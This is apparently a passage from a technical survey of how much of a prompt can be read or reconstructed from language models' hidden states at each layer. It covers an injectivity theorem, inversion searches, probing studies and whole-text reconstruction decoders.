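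The theorem doesn't cover OPT-2.7b, which uses ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it has a sharp corner there, and the theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU. Nikolaou and colleagues found smooth activation functions in all 18 model families they surveyed, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. Von Strauss expects the same informally for ReLU models but doesn't prove it. He also excludes training with low-precision updates or clipped gradients, both of which are common in practice. The theorem doesn't cover RoBERTa-large either, because it is an encoder.

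Nikolaou and colleagues also looked directly for collisions by comparing the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models. They found no two that were identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any pair grew from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Von Strauss found that most of this growth comes from the vectors getting longer, and that the distances stay roughly constant relative to vector length.

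### Recovering the text by search

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. It recovers the tokens from left to right. Once it has recovered "The ferry", it appends a candidate third token, runs the model up to that layer and compares the new vector with the observed one. It repeats this with other candidates until the vectors match, which identifies the correct token, and it uses gradients to decide which candidates to test first. In the worst case, it has to test the entire vocabulary at every position.

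On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing candidates in random order took over an hour. SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. It also works with noisy vectors if the error in each is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of competing candidates.

SipIt is a far more powerful decoder than a linear probe because it has access to a copy of the model and the preceding tokens. Its success shows that the information is there, but a search can fail even when the information is present. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) demonstrated this on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 10-token prompts from web text. Its method adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output vector matches the observed one, then looks for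 a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 2,000 nearby candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000.

They attribute the gain to the wider search, but they also doubled the optimisation steps from 1,000 to 2,000. The narrower search reached about 84% with 2,000 steps, so the extra candidates probably account for a little under half of the gain. The most frequent failures were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others.

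They then ran both versions and SipIt on the same 100 prompts. The two versions had exact-match rates of 73% and 96%, and SipIt had 100%. The vectors were identical in all three cases, so the whole difference comes from the search. SipIt was also the fastest, at 0.65 seconds per token compared with 17.8 and 30.6.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried a harder version of the problem on Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers. They optimised all the input embeddings at once, without fixing the earlier tokens first. They used one variant of the method for layer 2 and another for the deeper layers. The results below are for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens.

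| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 48% | 0.83 |
| 16 | 32% | 0.69 |
| 24 | 27% | 0.75 |
| 32 | 4% | 0.56 |

The F1 scores don't establish a steady loss of information, because they also depend on how well the search works. The model computes the vectors at layer 24 entirely from those at layer 16, so layer 24 can't contain more information about the text. Yet F1 rises from 0.69 to 0.75 between them. Dong and colleagues report that the search at layer 16 stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while the search at layer 24 kept improving until 30,000. The sharp drop at layer 32 might also be a failure of optimisation, though their experiment can't rule out a real loss. Even an imperfect search can recover much of a text. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they rebuilt a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 0.87.

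### What exact recovery leaves open

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than values the vector can take, so some prompts must produce the same vector. This limits the storage of long texts in one vector, but identifying a single token takes only 17 bits.

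Rounding matters more when it is coarse. Von Strauss found no collisions in his sample of web text and film reviews at normal precision, or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. He used one rounding scale for each layer, set by the largest number in it, so a few extreme values could have made the steps unusually coarse for all the other numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits and SipIt still recovered every token, but the vectors stayed at higher precision.

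The computation required is another limit. SipIt needs the vectors at all positions. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

The model's later layers can't run a search like SipIt's, so a linear decoder is arguably a better guide to what the next layer can use. The late fall in OPT-2.7b could therefore affect the model's computation even if no information has disappeared.

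*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) shows that it is difficult to find out what a model does use. Bell identified the 128 directions in a middle layer's vector along which small changes most affected next-token prediction. Contrary to what one would expect, deleting all 128 from Mistral-7B's vectors barely changed its predictions (by 0.06 nats), while keeping only those 128 ruined them. The pattern was reversed in GPT-2 models. The estimates for the larger models came from 200 examples and weren't stable, so they may not have picked out the right directions.

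Bell also tested whether adding random noise to the vectors could hide the prompt while leaving the predictions intact. None of 1,536 noise designs did even moderately well at both. This suggests that the information that identifies a text is hard to separate from what the model uses to predict. But the attacker only had to pick the right text out of a set of candidates, and choosing among 50,000 takes only about 16 bits. A model could preserve that much about a text without using the identity of each of its tokens.

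## How well can a token's own identity be read at each layer?

Probes identify a token best in or near the first layers. Two of the three studies compared here trained probes to identify the input token at every layer, and neither reports an early rise like the one in OPT-2.7b. The third probed for words instead of tokens and found early rises, but these have a simple cause. The studies disagree about whether the curve then falls steadily or reaches a low point in the middle and partly recovers.

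### Ordinary text and the last piece of a word

Feucht and colleagues trained their linear probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and tested them on 273,000 more. Each probe has separate weights for every vocabulary entry, but the training set has few examples per entry. The average is 13 for Llama-2-7b and about three for Llama-3-8b, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries.

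In Llama-2-7b, accuracy on the current token falls gradually through the layers on this ordinary text, while accuracy on the next token rises. The team also trained a probe on the bare embeddings, but reported its accuracy only in a plot.

Probe accuracy declines gradually on average, but it drops sharply and early at the last token of names and multi-token words. This drop is clear by around layer 10. Feucht and colleagues call it "erasure" and found it in 5,063 short factual prompts and at the ends of 80,606 words from Wikipedia. The drop is absent or much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. It also doesn't occur in single-token names, where a probe can still read the preceding token nearly every time.

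The word "northeastern" shows why a model might overwrite a token's identity. The word's last token is "astern", a nautical term unrelated to compass directions. To make sense of a sentence containing "northeastern", the model needs a vector at that position that represents the whole word. Feucht and colleagues suggest that building this vector overwrites information about the individual tokens.

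One test of the idea was a search for sequences whose tokens become much harder to read between layers 1 and 9. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences found in Wikipedia text were multi-token words or names. In Llama-3-8b, only 5% were, and the others included phrases such as "by per capita income". The search also missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. A large drop is therefore an unreliable sign that the model has just completed a word, particularly in Llama-3-8b.

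### How the pieces become a word

Two later studies looked at how the model assembles a word from its pieces. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that Llama-2-7b's tokeniser keeps whole, for instance feeding the model "po" and "or" instead of "poor". They then compared the vector at the last piece, near the end of the network, with the vector the model produces for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" (1 means the vectors point in the same direction), but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or", so the model largely failed to put that word back together.

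They then ran the failed split again, but replaced one component's output at "or" with the same component's output from the "poor" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, replacing the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed an average of 53% of the gap between the two runs. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the same replacement closed only 1%, while replacing the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in the identity of the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the current piece.

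The full word becomes readable somewhat later. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split single-token words in the same way and checked which input embedding best matched the vector at the last piece. In Llama-2-7b, the whole word's embedding was the best match more than 80% of the time at layer 15, after which the rate declined. Much of the match comes from the feed-forward steps. When the team deleted the few feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, using words with common suffixes such as "eating", the success rate fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect.

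Words that the tokeniser actually splits have no whole-word embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues instead copied the vector at the last piece into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced all the pieces of the original word 64% of the time.

That includes the last piece, the token that Feucht and colleagues' probes decode poorly at these depths. In many words, then, the token's identity is still present but in a form the probes can't decode. Their training included few examples of that form. Feucht and colleagues counted how often their test sequences occurred in the probes' training text, and the median was zero for both names and ordinary sequences. A probe can identify "astern" in an unfamiliar context as long as the vector still resembles other vectors for "astern". Once the vector stands for "northeastern",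 identifying its last piece depends on how the word is spelled, which a probe can't learn if the word is missing from its training text. The evidence that the token's identity is still present is weaker for the 22.6% of split words that Kaplan and colleagues couldn't recover from any layer.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The steps took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which introduces position during attention, and five to ten in models that add a learned position vector to each embedding, as OPT-2.7b does. If erasure accompanies assembly in OPT-2.7b too, the last pieces of words should become harder to read over the first several layers, but Wang and colleagues saw recoverability rise there.

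### Dictionary forms in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked"). If the tokeniser split the word, they probed the vector at its last piece. These are some of their linear-probe results on English text, at five depths from the embedding (0%) to the last layer (100%).

| Model | Type | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
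|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Encoder | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | Encoder | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2-Small | Decoder | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Decoder | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | Decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Decoder | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Decoder | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
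| Qwen2.5-7B | Decoder | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Accuracy starts between 0.8 and 1.0 and ends lower in every model. The encoders lose the most as a group, contrary to what Wang and colleagues' ranking would suggest, since it placed both encoders above every decoder. But the encoders here are also among the smallest models. BERT-Base and GPT-2-Small are about the same size and end at almost the same accuracy, so most of the contrast between encoders and decoders comes from comparing small encoders with large decoders, and from DeBERTa.

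Li and Subramani also trained a small neural network as a second probe. In BERT-Base's last layer it scored 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the linear probe, so part of the fall in the table reflects the linear probe's limits. In GPT-2-Small's last layer, though, it scored 0.075, compared with 0.53 for the linear probe, so the network, which had only 64 hidden units, failed to extract information that was clearly there.

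Grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, is much easier to read in the later layers. Linear accuracy stays at about 0.9 or higher at every depth in all the English models.

### An inverted U from split words

In Russian, Qwen2.5-7B's lexeme accuracy rises from 0.32 at the start to 0.96 a quarter of the way through the layers, then falls to 0.70 at the end. This is a clear inverted U in a decoder. The tokeniser explains the rise because it splits many Russian words into several pieces. At layer 0, the vector at the last piece contains no information about the other pieces, and attention adds that information in later layers.

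All four Qwen2.5 models that Li and Subramani tested start at the same accuracy, 0.315, although they differ in size and training. This is consistent with the starting accuracy depending on the tokeniser they share. The neural network probe does no better at layer 0, so the linear probe isn't the cause of the low score. In a small model trained only on Russian text, with a tokeniser suited to Russian, accuracy starts at 0.90 and falls steadily to 0.63. French and German show the same contrast. The slight early rises in the English results for OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B may also be due to the tokeniser.

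This can't be what happened in OPT-2.7b, because Wang and colleagues' decoder had to restore tokens, and a token's embedding identifies it however the tokeniser splits the word.

GPT-2 is a closer comparison for OPT-2.7b because it also adds a learned position vector to each embedding. Yet in all three GPT-2 sizes, lexeme accuracy is highest at layer 0, at 0.84 to 0.91. Li and Subramani calculated their linear probe's weights directly from a formula, with a small penalty on large weights. Short input vectors can slow gradient descent, but they can't slow this calculation. The results therefore support the idea that OPT-2.7b's low starting accuracy came from how Wang and colleagues trained their decoder, though only indirectly, because the models and targets differ.

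### What a probe can learn from random labels

A high lexeme score doesn't show that a model represents "walk" and "walked" as forms of one word. The probe might recognise each form and memorise which lexeme goes with it. To check for this, Li and Subramani ran a control task, the random-label test that Belinkov reviews. Its labels are assigned at random, so "walk" and "walked" might get unrelated ones. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random labels.

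For lexemes, the linear probe's selectivity was low at all five depths, never above 0.19 in English. At layer 0 of Pythia-6.9B, the probe got 98.0% of lexemes right and 98.2% of random labels. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of the high early accuracy. The results are therefore weak evidence about where a model stores the dictionary form of a word.

Low selectivity matters much less, though, when the question is whether a probe can read a word's identity. A probe can predict a random label only by recognising the word form, so its accuracy on random labels measures how readable that form is. This accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from lexeme accuracy, also falls with depth, from 0.76 to 0.41 in BERT-Base, from 0.81 to 0.47 in GPT-2-XL and from 0.87 to 0.63 in Llama-3-8B.

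The number of possible answers can't fully explain why lexeme accuracy falls with depth. Li and Subramani raise this possibility because a corpus contains far more lexemes than grammatical categories, which makes lexemes harder to predict. But accuracy also falls with depth in their control for grammatical form, which gives each word form a random grammatical label and so has few possible answers. It drops from 0.59 to 0.34 in BERT-Base and from 0.64 to 0.36 in GPT-2-XL.

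### Does training make words harder to read?

Li and Subramani repeated their probes on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B from different points in training. In both models, lexeme accuracy tends to be highest in the early checkpoints and to decline with further training. Accuracy on grammatical form is high from the start and improves slightly.

Kim found that the current token becomes harder to read with depth even in a network with random weights. The first Pythia checkpoint was saved after one training step, so it is practically untrained. If accuracy declines in later checkpoints, training must make tokens harder to read than the architecture alone does.

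Selectivity for lexemes rises over the same period. Selectivity is lexeme accuracy minus random-label accuracy, so random-label accuracy must be falling faster than lexeme accuracy. One reading is that information about exact word forms fades first, while the model increasingly represents forms of the same word in similar ways. Both models are decoders, and Li and Subramani had no saved copies of an encoder for comparison, so these results don't show whether next-token prediction in particular is responsible.

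### A low point in the middle

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern when they probed for the input token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models tuned to represent whole texts for tasks such as search. Accuracy is high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovers before falling again near the end.

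Their probe is much more constrained than Feucht and colleagues' probes. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and scores each vocabulary entry by the cosine similarity between the result and that entry's input embedding. The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages it from moving far. On bare embeddings, the probe is right before any training because it simply finds the nearest input embedding. This is the same check that would help settle why OPT-2.7b starts low. At greater depth, a low score could mean that the token is hard to read in any linear way, or that the vectors have moved away from the input embeddings in a way that a single matrix can't undo.

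A second experiment suggests that shared words still strongly affect how similar two sentences' vectors are in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues compared the vector for a sentence, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the vectors for a paraphrase ("Justin Fleming was native to") and a sentence that shares words but concerns someone else ("Andrew Durante is originally from"). The model fails the test if the paraphrase isn't the closer match. Failures were most common at about the same depths where the token probe was least accurate.

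| Study | Models | What the probe predicts | Probe | Shape over depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | Current token, ordinary text | Linear, separate weights for each token | Gradual fall |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b | Current token at the end of names and split words | The same | Sharp early fall |
| Li and Subramani | BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2, Pythia | Dictionary form, English | Linear, solved by formula | Steady fall |
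| Li and Subramani | Gemma-2, Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 | Dictionary form, English | The same | Low point at mid-depth, partial recovery |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two text-embedding models | Current token | One matrix, then similarity to input embeddings | Low point at mid-depth, partial recovery, late fall |

### Why do the curves disagree?

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Li and Subramani's figures for individual models also show the mid-depth dip in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, and a very faint one in Llama-3-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, lexeme accuracy rises from 0.69 at half depth to 0.79 at three-quarters. Li and Subramani describe accuracy as decreasing with depth in all English model families, and their main graph averages the models in broad groups. Their linear probe doesn't depend on the input embeddings, so Rizwan and colleagues' choice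 of probe can't be the only cause of the dip.

Another possible explanation for the dip is that a few very large values in the middle layers' vectors could dominate when a probe compares directions, but such values and the dip don't consistently occur together across models. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B stayed below about 40. GPT-2 and Pythia have large outliers but no dip, and OLMo-2 has the dip without the outliers.

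The clearest difference is between older and newer models. Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 trained on 2 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia and about 8 billion for GPT-2. More training might produce the dip, but these families differ in many other ways, and Llama-3-8B barely shows one after 15 trillion tokens. Researchers could test this by checking whether the dip appears only late in training in Li and Subramani's saved copies of OLMo-2.

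The probe and the text could still affect how deep the dip looks. Rizwan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which are full of names, so erasure at the ends of names would lower their average more than it would in the Pile. They also trained their probe on at most about 150,000 tokens per layer, roughly a third of what Feucht and colleagues used. Running both probes on the same model and text would separate these effects from differences between models, but nobody has done this yet.

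The later recovery may partly reflect vectors turning back towards the input embeddings. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models text split into single characters. At each layer, without training a probe, they took the five vocabulary entries whose input embeddings best matched the vector at each character, and counted how many of the text's usual tokens were among them. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, about a quarter of the tokens appeared in the early layers, and the count rose sharply only in the middle-to-late layers. But in Gemma-2-9B-It, most tokens appeared early and remained recoverable in later layers. Where vectors do turn back towards the input embeddings, Rizwan and colleagues' probe would score higher even if the vectors contained no more information than before.

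Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models use the recovered tokens. They chose a layer and, from there onwards, removed each token's direction from the vectors at its characters, then measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers, even though only a quarter of the tokens were recoverable there. It changed little when the removal started after the late rise, where most of the tokens were recoverable.

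## How much of the whole text can be rebuilt from a single position?

A position's vector starts with no information from the other tokens, so the information it holds about the whole text can increase with depth. In "The ferry left at noon", attention can add content from the four earlier words to the vector at "noon", layer by layer. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which applies to all the positions together.

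### When do the other tokens arrive?

Attention gathers earlier tokens at different depths, depending on what they are used for. It combines the pieces of a word first. Kaplan and colleagues found that in two-token words, the attention weight from the second token to the first is high in the first two or three layers and then falls by up to about 90%.

The last position can receive information about numbers much later. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, sums of the form A + B + C. After the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over many sums that had the same token there, which removed everything specific to the other numbers. They then let the last position draw on the others only in the next two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums it normally gets right, so two layers are enough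 to bring three numbers into one vector, although the intact model may use more. Under the same restriction, it solved 71% of the multiplication problems it normally gets right.

Information about a name can reach the last position even later. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could repeat a name from its prompt when the last position could draw on the name only within a window of 8 to 12 layers. The model failed with every window in the first half of the network. Two groups of layers did nearly all the copying, one just past the middle and one near the end.

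Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how deep in the network the last position still needs to gather information from earlier positions. They asked three models for the capital of Italy and, at one layer, replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. Doing this in the lower layers changed the answer to Paris, but doing it in the top third of the network had no effect, so the last position had already taken in the country by then. The cut-off can come later on other tasks. When Mistral-7B answered questions about a paragraph, freezing the vectors at earlier positions reduced its accuracy unless the freeze came after layer 30 of 32.

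In all these tasks, the last position takes in the few items that the next token depends on. But measuring how much of an ordinary passage ends up there requires a decoder that tries to reconstruct the whole passage from that position.

### Rep2Text

Rep2Text, the system that Zhao and colleagues built for this, consists of an adapter and a frozen language model, usually Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter is a small two-layer network that converts the last position's vector into 16 new vectors, one for each token of the passage. The language model receives these in place of word embeddings, together with an instruction, and writes out the passage one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues trained only the adapter, using 640,000 passages of 16 tokens from Wikipedia, to make each correct token more probable given the vectors and the correct tokens before it. They trained a separate adapter for every layer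 they tested and scored each one on 1,000 new passages.

Their main score, ROUGE-1, is essentially token F1 applied to words, regardless of order. ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of adjacent words.

A language model can write plausible Wikipedia prose without the vector, so the team ran two controls on Mistral-7B. In one, they trained the adapter on vectors paired with unrelated passages. Token F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.09, which is roughly the score the model can get from knowing Wikipedia's style alone. In the other, the system had to write each passage with its words in reverse order, and F1 was still 0.42. Fluency in English helps much less with reversed text, so it can't account for most of the recovered words.

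The controls don't show how much the language model fills in once the vector has supplied the topic. One passage listed 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards for best foreign-language film. The rebuilt version had 14 films and changed the ceremony to the 80th. It got the award's long name right, but the vector needn't have stored each word separately, since a few words make the rest easy to guess. Each word is still information about the text, but adding up the information word by word would count the same bits several times, as with "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles".

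In other respects the scores are too low, because a better decoder would presumably recover more. Doubling the training set from 320,000 to 640,000 passages raised token F1 from 0.48 to 0.51, and training the language model along with the adapter added 0.03 to ROUGE-1.

### The curves over depth

These are the ROUGE-1 scores for four decoder-only models at roughly matched depths, with Llama-3.1-8B writing out the text each time.

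| Model | 15% | 32% | 47% | 63% | 78% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Scores fall in the later layers of three of the four models. Llama-3.1-8B does best at layers 10 and 15, Llama-3.2-3B at layer 9 (layer 13 is about equal), and Mistral-7B at layer 15. With 1,000 test passages, the sampling error is a little under 0.01, so sampling error can't explain drops of 0.08.

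The rises before the peak are much less certain. In the two Llama models they are 0.01 or 0.02, no larger than the difference between Gemma's scores at adjacent layers 9 and 10 (0.02). On these numbers alone, the Llama curves could just as well be flat up to the middle layers.

The large rise comes before the first measurement. Zhao and colleagues didn't test layer 0, but we can roughly estimate its score from their controls. An adapter that learns nothing from the vector gets an F1 of about 0.09, and getting the last of 16 tokens right adds about 0.06, for a total of about 0.15. The last token may also hint at the topic, which would raise the score, but layer 0 should still score far below the 0.45 or more that all four models reach by layer 4 or 5. Most of what the adapter can detect must therefore arrive within the first few layers, well before the numbers and names in the experiments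 above.

In three models, the amount of text that an adapter trained on 640,000 examples can extract falls in the late layers. This needn't mean that the text is lost, since the injectivity theorem implies that the last vector still determines all of it.

Gemma-7B is an exception to the late fall. Its ROUGE-1 score rises to 0.64 at layer 26 of 28, the highest in the study, and all its other scores peak there too. The decoder is an unlikely cause, because Gemma-7B and Llama-3.2-3B have the same number of layers and the same vector size, so their adapters had the same shape and fed the same language model. Gemma also learned by predicting the next token, so that objective can't automatically cause a late fall in readable text, at least not one that begins in the middle layers. Gemma's scores could still drop in the last two layers, which the sweep didn't cover.

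A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, also graded how well the rebuilt texts preserved the topic and the named people, places and organisations, and the researchers converted its grades to a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral's best layer returned fewer of the words than Gemma's (0.55 compared with 0.64) but did better on names (0.75 compared with 0.64) and topic (0.92 compared with 0.86). In Llama-3.1-8B, the topic score barely changes with depth (0.91 from layer 10 to layer 20 and 0.88 at layer 30), while the score for sentence structure drops from 0.66 to 0.53.

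### Longer passages

The same pattern appears when passages get longer. The first four rows are for Llama-3.1-8B and the last two for Llama-3.2-3B, all at layer 10.

| Length in tokens | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Names | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 128 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
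| 256 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Between 8 and 64 tokens, ROUGE-1 falls by about 40% and ROUGE-2 by about 70%, while the score for names falls by 22% and the topic score by 12%. Names are recovered less well beyond 64 tokens. The smaller model explains little of the drop at 128 tokens, since it scored 0.69 on names at 16 tokens.

ROUGE-1 overstates how well the longest passages are rebuilt. Any two pages of English share many words like "the" and "of", so much of the 0.30 score at 256 tokens may be due to chance. ROUGE-2 is a better measure of how little of the wording survives. The topic scores, which came from GPT-4.1-mini, may also be slightly too high, since five people who graded 200 of the rebuilt passages were slightly stricter about names and topic.

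A single vector can hold a long text in a form that the model can unpack, so the vector's size isn't what limits recovery. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for a single input vector that would make a frozen Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a given text. They succeeded with up to 1,568 tokens from books and 792 tokens of random words, counting a success when the model got at least 99% of the tokens right given the correct ones before them. However, they had to optimise a new vector for each text, and nothing in ordinary training makes the model produce such a vector when it reads.

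### Why did Badger find so little?

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) concluded that language models' vectors typically contain relatively little information about the input, however large the model or its training set. This sounds like the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion.

The method is similar in outline. Badger froze a model, took the vector at the last position of the last layer, and trained a new decoder to regenerate the text from it. For small transformers and 512-token web texts, the share of tokens that the decoder put in the right place was as follows:

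- 4.7% for a transformer with random weights
- 5.0% for one trained to predict the next token
- 43% for an autoencoder, which is a model trained to compress a text into one vector and rebuild it.

The first two figures are probably little better than always guessing the most common token. On 256-token texts, the autoencoder got 95% of tokens right. A related design that mixes positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention got 99.6% right at that length and 92% at 512 tokens. The paper calls autoencoders' memory "nearly perfect", which fits the results on the shorter texts, but the transformer autoencoder got more than half the tokens wrong at 512.

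Much of the disagreement with Rep2Text disappears at matched lengths. Badger also tested larger, ready-made models:

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 40% | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 35% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 36% | 13% | 7% | 6% |

At 16 tokens, these figures are close to the ROUGE-1 score of 0.40 that Rep2Text got from layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. At 64 tokens the gap is wide, but the scores are hard to compare at that length because ROUGE-1 ignores word order, while Badger's score counts a word only if it is in the right position. Suppose a decoder rebuilds "The ferry left at noon" as "The old ferry left at noon". ROUGE-1 is 0.91, because all five words came back with one extra. Badger's score is 20%, because every word after "The" is one place too late. In a long passage, an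 extra word near the start would make all the shifted words after it count as wrong.

The other differences also favour Rep2Text. Badger read only the last layer, and in three of Zhao and colleagues' four models, recovery was worst at the deepest layer they tested, two layers before the end. Badger's decoder produces all the tokens from the vector at once, whereas Rep2Text's language model can use the words it has already generated. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. When Badger switched BERT-large from general web pages to mathematical ones, accuracy at 16 tokens rose from 40% to 72%, and Wikipedia passages, like mathematical pages, are often formulaic.

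Both results can therefore be true. The last vector is enough to rebuild a good part of a short passage, but only the topic and very little of the exact wording of a long one. Badger did not measure topic, so the claim about long passages rests on Zhao and colleagues.

Badger does not contradict the injectivity theorem either. Badger accepts that a model almost certainly gives different vectors to different texts, and tests whether a decoder can be found with limited computing, about 96 hours on an older type of graphics processor. The test also uses only one position, whereas Słowikowski and Majewski recovered nearly all their short prompts exactly from the last-layer vectors at every position.

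Badger's explanation is the training objective. Predicting one token normally requires only a handful of the earlier ones, and attention can go back to any earlier position, so next-token training doesn't reward packing the whole text into one vector. The autoencoder is good evidence for this, because a transformer of the same size kept far more of the text when it was trained to reconstruct it. This is evidence that next-token models don't gather the text in a readable form, but it doesn't show that they gather it and later discard it, which would take measurements at several layers.

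Another experiment suggests that a model can learn to retain text with little loss in next-token accuracy. Badger built models in which an encoder compresses each 256-token chunk into one vector for a decoder to use. After next-token training alone, the decoder got 44% of tokens right when it had to copy earlier text, about the same as its accuracy on new text. Adding copying to the training raised copying accuracy to 86%, while next-token accuracy fell from 43.2% to 42.1%.

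### Fading along the text

The fall with length raises the possibility that early tokens fade as more text follows them. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this directly. The experiment runs a model on two different prompts followed by the same human-written continuation. At each later position, any remaining difference between the two runs' vectors must come from the prompt. The difference shrinks roughly as a power of the distance t from the prompt:

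difference ∝ t^(−α)

In the deeper layers of trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, α is mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to a quarter of its size when the distance grows tenfold. This rate hardly depends on how much the prompt was changed. In the last measured layer of a small Pythia model, α was 0.69 when the prompts differed by one word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences.

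Much of this decline occurs because attention is divided among more tokens as the text grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 28-token prompt would get half of it at a position 28 tokens later and under 3% after 1,000 tokens. Later tokens that have absorbed information from the prompt can pass it on, which slows the decline, but Xiang found that training weakens this relay early on. To test whether dilution is the cause, Xiang added a boost to the prompt's attention scores that grew with distance. This cut α in the last measured layer from 0.65 to 0.25, but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 16%. An equal boost to the start of the continuation cut α only to 0.53.

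Fading along the text means that later positions take in less information from the prompt, which is different from loss across layers. The causal mask keeps the vectors at the prompt's own positions exactly the same however much text follows, so a probe there would recover the tokens as well as before.

The two kinds of curve can run in opposite directions. In the small Pythia model, α is 0.97 in layer 1 and 0.63 in layer 9, so between 16 and 1,024 tokens after the prompt, the difference shrinks to about 2% of its starting size in layer 1 but only to about 7% in layer 9. Far from the prompt, the deeper layer has kept more of its original trace because relay has acted over more layers. From layer 3 onwards, α changes little with depth, so the trace weakens with distance at about the same rate in all these layers, with no sign of a special loss near the output.

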